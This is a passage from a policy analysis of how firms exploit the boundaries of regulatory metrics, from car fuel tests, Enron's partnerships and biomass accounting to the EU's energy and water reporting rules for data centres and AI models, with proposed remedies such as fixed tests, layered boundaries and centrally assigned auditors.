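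Carmakers had plenty of room to improve their test results because they funded the facilities that ran the test and the rules did not expressly forbid modified cars. According to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019), firms removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Because the test used a known series of speeds, engineers could also tune an engine to it.

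To measure the effect, Reynaert and Sallee compared official ratings with the fuel that 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, mostly in company cars, bought with a payment card. Drivers entered their odometer reading at the pump, which produced 24 million usable records. Cars released around 1998, at the start of the period, used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55 percent. They concluded that about 65 percent of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false.

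Drivers, roads and traffic also changed over those years, and people may drive an efficient car less carefully. The study tested these explanations. Controlling for the car's model and fuel, the date and the distance driven reduced the estimated rise in the gap from 43 percentage points to 41. Allowing for the car's age brought it down to 34. All ten brands with the most data showed a large increase.

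The study had no comparison group because every carmaker faced the EU limits at once. Several countries also tied car taxes to the same ratings in the same years, so the study can't separate the effect of the limits from that of the taxes. Fuel records also can't show whether a car did better in the laboratory because its seams were taped or because it used a legitimate technology that happens to work better there. There is strong evidence that the official gains were largely false, but only weak evidence about what any one carmaker intended.

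Volkswagen is the exception because it lied to regulators, whereas carmakers that over-inflated their tyres took advantage of a vague procedure. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect an emissions test and change how the engine ran. The software concealed nitrogen oxides rather than CO2, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

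Car buyers may have gained from lawful gaming. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that it lowered carmakers' costs, and so their prices, by enough to outweigh the harm to buyers misled by the ratings. The harm was to the climate, because emissions fell by less than they appeared to. At $40 a tonne of CO2, the gap was worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

### A better test and a new gap

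From 2017 the EU phased in a new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), to represent real driving better. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study for the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the result using fuel records that German drivers log on a website. Under the old test, the gap rose from 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 percent for those registered in 2016. That peak is lower than the Dutch one, probably in part because most of the German drivers own their cars. Under the new test, the gap was 11 to 12 percent for cars registered from 2021 to 2023.

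Fuel meters inside the cars give higher figures, 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. The new test narrowed the gap, which has since started to grow again.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, have a much larger gap. Their official rating depends on the utility factor, an assumption about how much of their driving is electric. Suppose a car emits 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre with its engine running and none on its battery. If the rule assumes that owners drive it on the battery for 85 percent of the distance, its rating is

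160 g × (1 − 0.85) = 24 g per kilometre.

If its owner seldom plugs it in and drives only 30 percent of the distance on the battery, it emits 112 grams.

The difference on European roads is larger still. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. For those registered in 2024, Popa (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, reports 145 grams against an official 24, based on meter data from 220,000 cars. The calculation comes from Transport & Environment, which campaigns against the carmakers on this issue, but it continues the trend in the research council's figures.

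Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28 percent, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Much of the real improvement came from the growing number of fully electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average still fell by 16 percent, but estimated emissions on the road fell by 1 percent.

Officials wrote the utility factor and owners decide whether to plug in, so carmakers didn't falsify it. Their intent is easier to see in their lobbying over its correction. The EU tightened the factor in 2025, and the European carmakers' association, ACEA, asked it to cancel the next correction, according to Popa. On 28 November 2026, a day before that correction was due to apply, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, as Potter reports in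 *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The EU still has to adopt the proposal. If it does, carmakers will keep a rating that regulators' own data contradict.

### Zero grams per serving

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and since 2006 labels on packaged food in the United States have had to state how much of it a serving contains. Manufacturers round any amount below 0.5 grams per serving down to zero.

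A biscuit with 0.45 grams of trans fat in a 30-gram serving can legally be labelled as having zero. Someone who eats four servings takes in 1.8 grams, close to the World Health Organization's upper limit of 2.2 grams a day for a 2,000-calorie diet. When New York City health officials checked 4,340 top-selling packaged foods from 2012, 9 percent contained partially hydrogenated oil, and 84 percent of those foods were labelled as having zero trans fat.

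This doesn't show that manufacturers aimed for the threshold, and the evidence of intent is weaker here than in the other cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a reference serving for each kind of food, which limits how far a firm can shrink the serving, and the same rounding already applied to saturated fat. A biscuit with 0.45 grams of trans fat might be an old recipe, or its maker might have removed most of the trans fat and stopped when the label reached zero. Ito and Sallee's method could distinguish these explanations if products cluster just below 0.5 grams. But the label shows zero for both 0.05 and 0.45 grams, so researchers would have to analyse the food itself.

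Most of the change was real. Government scientists found that the level of trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58 percent between 2000 and 2009, which rounding on labels could not have caused. The label can't explain the whole drop, though, because New York and other places also restricted trans fat in restaurants during those years.

The FDA left the rounding rule in place, but in 2015 it decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, and manufacturers had to stop most uses by June 2018. Denmark had already chosen a different unit in 2003, when it limited industrial trans fat to 2 grams per 100 grams of fat, and the EU has applied the same limit since 2021. If the imaginary biscuit contains 9 grams of fat per serving, its 0.45 grams of trans fat come to 5 grams per 100 grams of fat, well over the limit whatever the serving size.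 No regulator has defined a prompt, so an AI company that reports energy per prompt has more freedom to choose its unit than a biscuit maker does.

### Enron's partnerships

In the 1990s, American accounting rules let a company leave a partnership's assets and debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the partnership and invested at least 3 percent of the partnership's assets, with that money kept at risk. Accountants call such an arrangement a special purpose entity. With $3 million of outside money, a company could keep an entity with $100 million of assets off its books.

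Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, dealt with several such partnerships that its own employees ran. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes them for a special committee of Enron's board. In 1997 a Californian pension fund was about to leave an investment partnership with Enron. Without a replacement partner, Enron would have had to add the partnership's debt to its own accounts. An Enron employee, Michael Kopper, set up a company called Chewco to buy the pension fund's share. Enron and Kopper found no outside investor to provide the required 3 percent and financed the purchase almost entirely with debt. Enron still left both Chewco and the partnership off its books.

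In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and for another partnership that had failed the same test.

| Year | Net income first reported ($ million) | Removed by the correction ($ million) | Debt added ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

Over the four years, the correction removed 19 percent of the profit that Enron had reported.

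Chewco is the best-known part of the story but weak evidence of a plan to exploit the 3 percent rule, because Enron didn't meet the rule. Powers and colleagues point out that anyone acting in Enron's interest had every reason to comply, since compliance would have kept the debt off the books lawfully. They couldn't determine whether the failure to comply was due to carelessness, bad judgement or Kopper putting himself first. Kopper, who with a friend received more than $10 million from an investment of $125,000, declined to explain the failure, and so did Andersen, Enron's auditor. Hart Energy reported at the time that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said the auditors had made a judgement about the smaller entity that turned out to be wrong, but that in Chewco's case they apparently hadn't been given critical information. Andersen was defending itself, and it had earned $5.7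 million for advice on these partnerships on top of its audit fees.

The evidence of deliberate design is much stronger for a group of entities called the Raptors. Enron held investments that might lose value, and it recorded contracts under which the Raptors would cover any losses. In a real hedge of this kind, a company pays a solvent outsider to take the risk. The Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was insuring itself. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. When the stock and the investments fell together, the Raptors couldn't pay.

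Enron also sold assets shortly before the end of a reporting period and bought them back afterwards, including five of the seven interests it sold to its partnerships in late 1999. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the buyer from loss in three of these deals, but they accepted that some of the repurchases could have innocent explanations. The evidence is clearer for a sale to the bank Merrill Lynch. Enron had secretly promised to arrange a resale within six months and guaranteed a 15 percent return, and U.S. Senate investigators called the sale a sham. A firm may lawfully sell an asset to improve its year-end accounts if the buyer takes on the risk, but if the firm secretly promises to take the asset back, the deal is a loan reported as a sale.

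The committee could not compel testimony, and one of its three members had sat on Enron's board throughout. Criminal cases later filled some of the gaps in its account. Kopper pleaded guilty in 2002, and Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who ran several of the partnerships, pleaded guilty in 2004.

In 2003 American standard-setters replaced the 3 percent test with a rule that a company had to include an entity in its accounts if the company stood to bear most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its gains. Some banks responded by selling outsiders a thin slice of notes that would absorb most of the expected losses, which kept very large investment vehicles off their books until the financial crisis. In 2009 the standard-setters changed the test again and based it mainly on who has the power to direct the entity's most important activities. This test is harder to satisfy on paper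 than a fixed percentage, but it requires more judgement from auditors, whom the companies pay.

### Out of California

California's carbon market, which began in 2013, makes industrial plants pay for their emissions if they emit more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. No other state regulated industrial emissions in this way at the time, so a company with factories both in California and elsewhere could cut its bill by moving production out of the state.

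In *Real effects of climate policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) tested whether companies did so. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in outcomes for firms affected by the policy with the change over the same period for unaffected firms. According to Fisher College of Business' *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?*, the data cover 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015.

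Only financially constrained firms, those with limited access to capital, moved emissions and output from California to similar plants with spare capacity in other states. Firms with easier access to capital did not do this, and their total emissions did not fall. The constrained firms' total emissions rose, so California's accounts could show a reduction at plants whose owners were emitting more overall.

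High Californian wages, rents or electricity prices could also drive production away, but they would affect rich companies too, so the difference between the two groups helps to rule them out. A carbon price plausibly burdens a firm more if it can't easily borrow to buy allowances or install cleaner equipment. The study covers only three years of the market and leaves out utilities and unlisted companies. It shows that firms responded to a cost, but not that any of them wanted to appear cleaner. Moving production to another state is legal whatever the reason.

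Emissions can also leave a state without any company moving a plant, because customers may switch to suppliers in other states. California tries to limit this by giving industries that face outside competition free allowances in proportion to what they produce, so a factory that cuts production there loses some of them. The state also counts the emissions of imported electricity. Sellers could avoid the resulting charge by sending hydropower to California and coal power to the hydropower's former customers, so the state prohibits this practice, which it calls resource shuffling. Companies have similarly met climate targets with certificates from existing wind farms and dams.

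#### Selling the field

Oil companies can remove emissions from their accounts by selling oil fields. A company's target normally covers the assets it owns or operates, so selling an old field with high emissions lowers the company's total, but the field's own emissions fall only if the new owner runs it better.

Sometimes an oil field's new owner runs it worse. Shell, Total and Eni sold their shares in a group of Nigerian fields in 2021. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, used satellite images to study one of those fields, Umuechem. It found little routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas) in the years before the sale and much more afterwards. One field can't establish a pattern. The sellers also had other reasons to leave, since oil theft, spills and lawsuits had troubled companies in the Niger Delta for decades. Without board papers that discuss emissions, nobody can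 say how much a climate target contributed to such a sale.

GHG Protocol's corporate standard requires companies to recalculate their base-year emissions after a large sale. Suppose a company emitted 50 million tonnes in its base year and then sells a field that accounted for 10 million. Its emissions appear to fall by 20 percent, to 40 million. If it also removes the field from the base year, both figures are 40 million and the apparent cut disappears. This corrects the seller's trend but doesn't ensure that anyone still reports the field's emissions, because the buyer may be a private company that publishes nothing.

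### Wood that counts as zero

Burning wood releases about 112 kg of CO2 per gigajoule of heat by the standard factors governments use, compared with about 95 kg for ordinary coal. A power station that switches from coal to wood emits around 18 percent more at the chimney for the same heat, but in carbon markets it reports zero emissions from burning the wood.

Energy accounts record zero carbon emissions from burning wood to avoid double counting. National greenhouse gas inventories already count the carbon in a tree as a loss from the forest when loggers cut it down. This works as long as every country counts and limits its forest losses. But the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, limited energy emissions in rich countries and left most of the world's forests outside any limit. A country that didn't have to account for cutting wood could therefore export it to one that didn't have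 to account for burning it.

Searchinger, Hamburg and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing a Critical Climate Accounting Error*, pointed out that clearing an old forest to burn its wood counted as a 100 percent reduction in energy emissions. The same error affected the EU's carbon market and a climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in June 2009, according to Princeton University's *Study: Accounting error undermines climate change laws* (2009). The researchers cited a modelling study of what would happen if the whole world pursued a strict climate target under this accounting. It estimated that energy crops would replace virtually all natural forests and savannahs by 2065, releasing up to 37 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, about as much as fossil fuels emit today. No one adopted that policy, and the projection is better evidence of the direction of the incentive than of its likely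 size.

Drax, in northern England, was once Britain's largest coal-fired power station. It converted four of its six units to burn wood pellets, most of which come from North America. Burning the wood emits more than 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year, but Drax needs no carbon allowances for those emissions.

The British government openly subsidised this conversion to replace coal, so the motive is clear. Its defenders argue that new trees will absorb the carbon again, but the strength of that argument depends on the wood. Sawmill waste would have rotted and released much of its carbon within years, so burning it adds little. Whole trees may take decades to grow back, yet the rule counts the emissions from burning them as zero immediately. Searchinger and colleagues would credit only the carbon from additional plant growth or from waste. Switching to wood could therefore be a real improvement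 for some shipments of pellets and only an accounting gain for others.

The EU now counts emissions from burning wood as zero only if the wood meets sustainability criteria, and it has given member states separate targets for the carbon their land absorbs. The criteria mostly concern where and how loggers may cut, and they don't measure how much carbon a forest has lost. As with land cleared for biofuels, the carbon losses that are hard to measure happen away from where the fuel is burned. The EU's AI rules leave a similar gap for answers generated on servers outside the EU.

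### A boundary that held

Congress created the US Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The owner of each large generating unit must hold one allowance for every ton the unit emits, and the program caps the total number of allowances. Coal-fired units must have chimney instruments that measure sulphur dioxide continuously, and their owners send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency.

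This leaves an owner few choices to exploit. The cap is in tons, so the rule has no denominator. The instruments run whenever the unit does, so there are no special test conditions. Selling the power station doesn't help, because the duty to hold allowances passes to the buyer. The boundary covers the whole contiguous United States, so moving production from Ohio to Georgia gains nothing. If an instrument fails, the owner must use substitute values, which get higher as failures become longer or more frequent, so leaving a monitor broken usually means needing more allowances.

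Emissions from the plants in the programme fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, far below that year's cap of 8.95 million, and nearly every plant complied every year. Rain gauges across the eastern states provide independent evidence of the fall, having recorded a large drop in sulphate over the same period. The programme was not the only cause. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive to plants in the Midwest, and later air-quality rules required further cuts.

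The boundary is still narrow, since it leaves out coal mining and the waste from the scrubbers that remove sulphur from the smoke. That suits a rule about acid rain, which comes from chimney emissions. But continuous metering would not have fixed the accounting for wood, because even if the same kind of instrument records a wood-burning plant's CO2 to the nearest ton, a carbon market's rules can still set the figure to zero.

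The EU has had a comparable source of data on cars since 2021, when it began requiring new cars to carry the fuel meters that revealed the gap in plug-in hybrids. The European Commission presents the meters as one of several measures to keep test values close to reality, and *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, from the EU's research centre, uses readings from 7.7 million cars. But the EU still judges whether a carmaker complies by calculating its fleet's average from laboratory values, so a carmaker can meet its target with plug-in hybrids that emit six times their rating.

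## How can a rule be written so that its boundary is hard to exploit?

The EU's rules for data centres and AI models leave loopholes similar to those carmakers and power companies found. Outsiders have had little chance to check whether AI firms use them, because the first labels are not due until August 2027 and the Model Documentation Forms are confidential.

### Openings in the current rules

| Opening | What a firm could gain | Evidence of use |
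|---|---|---|
| Keeping a site below 500 kW, or splitting it between owners | No reporting and no label | Only possible; no public case |
| "N/A" for missing energy data | No figure for training energy | Unknown, because the forms are secret |
| Choosing the prompt | A much lower figure per answer | Documented in voluntary reports |
| Renting computing abroad | Energy and water stay out of the EU database | Renting is documented, but not as a way to avoid reporting |
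| Gas turbines on site | A PUE that hides wasted fuel | Turbines are documented, but not as a way to improve a grade |
| Reclaimed water | An A for water | The practice is documented, but it began before the label |

Splitting a large AI data centre into smaller sites to stay under the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold makes little sense. The invented data centre has an average IT load of 11.4 megawatts, so its owner would need at least 23 separate sites to keep each below the threshold. The threshold matters more for a company that already has many small sites. A site with 499 kilowatts of IT equipment running all year uses 4.4 GWh. A company with a hundred such sites would use more than four times the IT energy of the invented data centre and report none of it.

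Operators can stay out of the database more simply by not reporting. According to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), about 770 data centres had reported by April, 36 percent of those eligible. That implies about 2,140 eligible sites. It also explains Mereu's doubtful figure of 770 sites required to report, which matches the number that did report. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data reliable. Not all of this is evasion, since many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data in the first round, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

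The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) calls the "N/A" entry a loophole but gives no example of a provider exploiting it. Some providers would have an honest reason to use it, as the French laboratory Kyutai did when it couldn't say where its rented computers were. Providers can also leave the Code of Practice altogether. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that they may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. The Code's drafters based the inference benchmark on a clause about how a model is developed, so a provider could argue that the law never required the benchmark.

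The evidence that a boundary can be exploited is strongest for the choice of prompt. Ebert and colleagues note that Google and Mistral published per-answer figures without disclosing their total use or fully describing a representative prompt. In the AI Energy Score's tests, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning, and some used 150 to 700 times as much as their own base model. A provider that measured a short question with reasoning switched off could publish an accurate figure that reflects little of its customers' use.

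Firms move computing across borders when a rule gives them a strong enough reason. Chinese AI companies have rented data centres in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China. Having to report energy use is a much weaker reason to move than access to chips, and no company is known to have moved to avoid it. A limit on PUE or water use could change that.

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without air permits, and county officials treated them as temporary equipment that needed none in its first year. The EU's energy grade may also have a gap for gas turbines. Turbines that turn 40 percent of their fuel into electricity would burn 300 GWh of gas to supply the invented data centre with 120 GWh. The data centre gets a B, with a PUE of 1.2, if the operator counts the electricity, and a G, with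 a PUE of 3.0, if it counts the gas. Under the March draft, operators had to include fuel for backup generators and for cooling, but fuel for a turbine that runs all year fits neither category.

Reclaimed water is harder to call exploitation, because the same pipe can spare drinking water and earn an undeserved A.

### Several boundaries and one fixed test

A rule could require firms to report figures for the chips, the servers, the building and the power supply side by side, with each boundary containing the one before it. If a firm moves energy use out of one layer, the increase then appears in another on the same page. Google's paper comes close to this for a prompt. This approach requires extra metering, which large operators mostly have and small ones often lack. Companies would also be able to advertise only the smallest of the four figures, so the rule could let them quote any layer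 as long as they print the figure for the widest boundary next to it.

The page also needs totals, because energy per query can fall while total use rises. In 2009 Google estimated that a web search used 0.3 Wh, and in 2025 that a median Gemini prompt used 0.24 Wh, a fifth less. Estimates collected by Ebert and colleagues show searches rising from 792 billion to about 5 trillion a year over the same period. If every search now used as much energy as that prompt, the total would have risen about fivefold, from about 240 GWh to 1,200 GWh. Ebert and colleagues report a sixfold rise, which is closer to the growth in the number of searches.

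If a rule fixed the set of test tasks, providers couldn't choose their own prompts. Running 10,000 tasks at 3 Wh each would use only 30 kWh, and most of the cost would be engineers' time. But such tests are a poor measure of electricity use in practice. Bistline, in *An open framework for AI emissions measurement*, estimates the yearly emissions from a hypothetical company's AI use at 54 tonnes of CO2e from a common benchmark, but at 3 to 4 tonnes from the most detailed data available. Research that Bistline cites found that benchmarks can overstate real electricity use by a factor of 4 to 20 because they don't batch requests. A regulator should therefore use the test to rank models and meter readings to get totals.

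Providers would tune their models to the test, as carmakers tuned engines for laboratory tests. The regulator can replace some of the tasks each year and keep the new ones secret until test day. It can also compare each model's test result with its metered average. If the gap widened every year, as it did for European cars, the test would no longer be a good measure of actual use.

### Fixed meters and both electricity methods

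Even with the rack-level meters in the July draft, fans inside the rack count as IT equipment. A rule could count all added cooling units as overhead wherever they are, so the invented data centre would keep its PUE of 1.20 after moving its fans. This would take another meter in each rack, or about 285 meters if a rack averages 40 kilowatts. The harder problem is that designs change faster than official lists. Pumps for liquid cooling may serve both the servers and the room, and nobody can easily meter the small fans built into a server. Inspectors would also need the main meter, because its reading doesn't change when equipment moves within the building. If a site's PUE improves while its total electricity use and its computing stay the same, its operator has probably moved the boundary.

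Reporting emissions by both the location-based and the market-based method takes little extra work, because both start from the same electricity reading, and the results can differ enormously. *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025), a policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, cites an analysis of Meta's data centres in 2022. Meta reported 273 tonnes of CO2 by the market-based method, which counts its clean-energy purchases, while the location-based method, which uses the average mix of its grids, gives more than 3.8 million. The memo calls this a 19,000-fold increase, but the two figures give about 14,000. The ratio means little with a denominator so close to zero, so the 3.8 million tonnes is the more useful figure.

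Companies that buy clean power object that a location-based figure gives them no credit and weakens their reason to buy. The objection has some force for a long contract that pays for a new wind farm, but very little for a €1 certificate. The market-based figure would also still appear on the same page.

### Owners, hosts and tenants

For decades, US air pollution regulators have counted neighbouring equipment in the same industry and under common control as a single source when deciding whether the strictest rules apply. The same approach would add together data halls that one company divides among its subsidiaries. Someone would have to check ownership, and companies could write contracts to avoid the definition of control, much as Enron did to keep partnerships off its books. The approach also fits badly where many unrelated tenants share a building.

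A rule based on a physical test is harder to avoid through contracts. According to the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), Germany applies its threshold to a data centre's connected power instead of its installed IT power. A site with 480 kilowatts of IT equipment and a PUE of 1.5 draws 720 kilowatts, so it falls below a 500-kilowatt threshold for IT power but exceeds the same threshold for connected power. The grid operator also has a record of the connection. Other member states could do the same, since they may lower the EU threshold but not raise it, as EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive* explains.

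The "N/A" entry resulted from missing data, so the rule should require hosts to give each customer the energy readings for the machines it rents. Hosts also lack data from some customers. According to Uptime Intelligence, some tenants who bring their own servers believe that reporting is entirely the host's job, although the host can't report on those servers without their help. After a meeting with national officials, EUDCA listed as unsettled whether hosts are liable when customers don't forward their data. Uptime Intelligence proposes that whoever runs the IT equipment report its capacity directly to the database under an anonymous identifier, so that the host never sees it.

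An EU duty on hosts would not bind a host in Virginia or Malaysia. The developer is easier to reach, because it wants to sell its model in the EU. If the developer can't get a reading, the regulator could enter a deliberately high default in place of "N/A". The Form's example came to about 7,200 megawatt-hours at the chips' full rated power. Multiplying by 1.74 for the rest of the IT equipment, as the Allen Institute for AI did, and by a PUE of 1.2 gives a default of about 15,000 megawatt-hours. Chips seldom run at full power for months, so a developer with a real reading would nearly always report less than the default. The US Acid Rain Program uses the same incentive when a power station's instrument fails.

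Small developers would bear most of the burden, since they have little influence over the cloud companies they rent from. Jhaveri and Palat suggest letting cloud providers report in aggregate for start-ups. Larger firms may not mind measuring, because Bistline finds that AI companies' own emissions figures have been lower than modelled ones. However, the companies that publish are probably those with good figures, so the others' figures may be less favourable.

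### Reviewing the definitions

The EU will review its rating scheme by the end of 2028 and every three years after that. Possible changes listed by Linklaters include a composite score, indicators for the efficiency of IT equipment and partial auditing. Google's energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year, so three years is a long time between reviews. Jhaveri and Palat propose that a standing committee, led by the US standards agency NIST, revise the metrics whenever needed, for instance as AI agents make energy per query less useful.

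Every revision makes new figures harder to compare with past ones and may penalise a firm that invested under the old definition. Publishing both the old and the new figure for a year would soften both problems. Lobbying is the greater danger. The EU had set a date in advance for correcting its rating of plug-in hybrids, yet the Commission proposed postponing the correction the day before it was due. A timetable makes such a postponement visible but doesn't prevent it.

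### Who pays the auditor?

A well-drawn boundary is of little use if the figures reported within it are false. The best evidence on how to get honest reporting comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept this system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors according to how accurate their reports were.

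Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their chimneys. Independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, as Japanese cars clustered just above the weights that earned easier targets. In the reformed group, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so a lack of skill was unlikely to be the problem. Pollution also fell in the reformed group, by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. Most of the drop came from the plants that polluted most, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

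The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the results whether assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating measurements had the largest effect. Gujarat's old system was also unusually corrupt, and a large auditing firm in Europe has more reputation to lose than a small laboratory in Surat. Because the experiment was randomized, it is still much stronger evidence than most regulators have when they design an audit.

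Electricity use is easier to audit than smoke because the utility has its own reading. The auditor's judgement matters more in deciding which GPU-hours belonged to which model, whether a failed run counts, and how to attribute the use of idle servers. A firm that hires its own auditor can look for one who is lenient on these questions, and the auditor can favour the firm without lying. The EU's draft rules let operators report that they hold third-party certification. If operators choose and pay the certifier, the rules would rely on the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

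Alternatively, operators could pay a fee into a common fund and officials could assign the auditors. At an illustrative €10,000 per audit, checking all 2,140 eligible sites would cost about €21 million a year, and checking a random fifth would cost €4.3 million. The full price would be small for the invented data centre, whose electricity costs €6 million (120 GWh at €50 per megawatt-hour). For a site at the 500-kilowatt threshold, the audit would cost nearly 4 percent of the electricity bill, which is a good reason to check small sites by random sample.

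### Three attempts at a common method

The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that Microsoft and other software companies founded, has extended its carbon-intensity specification to AI. The base specification is already an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031. Its formula is

score = (energy × carbon intensity of the local grid + share of hardware emissions) ÷ units of service.

The share of hardware emissions is the footprint of making the hardware, multiplied by the fraction of its life and of its capacity that the user reserved. In the invented data centre, an answer takes 0.24 Wh on a grid that emits 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. A chip that took 600 kg of CO2e to make, lasts three years and gives 1,000 answers an hour adds 0.023 grams. The score is

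0.072 g + 0.023 g = 0.095 g per answer,

or about 0.24 kg per million tokens if an answer has 400. Because the formula uses reserved time, a customer has to count machines that it holds idle. Hours that nobody reserved still belong to no one.

Watershed, which sells emissions-accounting software, uses kilograms of CO2e per million tokens and includes training in that figure. Bistline, its head of science, estimates that training makes up 32 to 56 percent of a model's footprint, depending on assumptions about training electricity and lifetime use. Adding training on that basis would raise the invented score from 0.24 kg to between 0.35 and 0.54 kg.

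A technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025, covers the environmental sustainability of AI systems. It describes factors that someone measuring these systems might consider, including workload, carbon, waste and location, and lists possible metrics without recommending a particular set.

| | Software Carbon Intensity for AI | ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025 | Watershed's framework |
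|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One for the provider, another for the consumer | The life cycle, described but not fixed | Training, answers, building overhead and hardware |
| Unit | Per token, image, second of video or agent's workflow; for providers, per FLOP, training token or parameter | None preferred | Million tokens |
| Missing data | Estimates | No rule | Three tiers by quality of data |
| Independent checks | None required | None, as it sets no requirements | None yet; proposes a standard disclosure table for AI companies |

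A regulator couldn't adopt any of these methods without changes. The Green Software Foundation's method lets providers choose among three units for training, and a developer that picks emissions per parameter can improve its score by making the model larger. Both carbon methods measure chatbots by the token, which doesn't penalise a model for long reasoning. The foundation's unit for agents, a completed workflow, is better in this respect. Its method also excludes carbon offsets and calculates emissions from the local grid, so providers can't use energy certificates to lower their scores. The foundation lists the method's weaknesses, including scarce hardware data, self-reported scores and the unresolved choice between average and marginal emissions.

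Watershed's single boundary is simpler to enforce, but if a rule let firms choose between its tiers, they could report the same use as 54 tonnes or as 3. Watershed's customers also have an interest in low figures, though Bistline is right that data from real services are better than a benchmark run on one machine.

### Industry's objections

DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, considers performance standards for data centres premature and possibly harmful. It wants a phased approach, partly because water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse affect one another. With 36 percent of sites reporting, it has a fair case for delaying limits, but not for delaying data collection, because the Commission needs the data to decide where to set those limits.

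Peters also objects that the label's new low-emission energy factor recognises renewables and nuclear power but excludes geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries. EU law classes geothermal energy as renewable, so excluding it would be odd. A battery only returns electricity that was already generated, so counting its output as a separate clean source would count that electricity twice.

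The longest-running dispute is over whether data on individual sites should be secret. In its first draft of the reporting rules, in December 2023, the Commission said it would publish data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE each proposed an identical article that made all information on individual sites confidential, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word, Schmidt and Joyner found. Companies argue that site data reveals commercially sensitive information. Microsoft told the reporters that it supports more transparency while protecting confidential business information. Ten legal scholars said the clause could break EU transparency rules, and one of them, Kristina Irion, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental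 footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked in May for the clause to be removed.

People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it fears operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. Nearly two thirds of eligible sites hadn't reported even with the promise of secrecy, so the promise has achieved little, although publication might have made things worse. Fines for failing to report would address that fear more directly. The trade-secret argument is strongest for figures such as a model's GPU-hours or number of requests, from which a competitor could estimate costs, and weakest for the water a site takes from a town's supply.

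A yearly total in litres or gigawatt-hours does not reveal the floor plans, cable routes or backup fuel locations that an attacker might want. The EU rules already exempt data centres used for defence and civil protection.

To address cost, Jhaveri and Palat propose six months of voluntary reporting, followed by a mandatory scheme for sites above about 10 megawatts of IT load. The scheme would cover the invented data centre but not most server rooms. A threshold this high needs the rule for adding related sites together, because an operator could otherwise avoid the scheme by splitting a 15-megawatt campus in two. Under a much lower threshold, the operator might have to split the campus into thirty, which is far less practical.

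### A specimen disclosure

The tables below apply the remedies to the invented data centre with its cooling towers, and to a model that its developer trains and runs there. The developer's assistant sends 40 percent of its prompts to this model and the rest to a small open model that another firm trained. The one new assumption is that the assistant gives 10 billion answers a year.

| The site, one year | Figure | Basis |
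|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 120 GWh, an average of 13.7 megawatts | Main meter, checked against the utility's bills |
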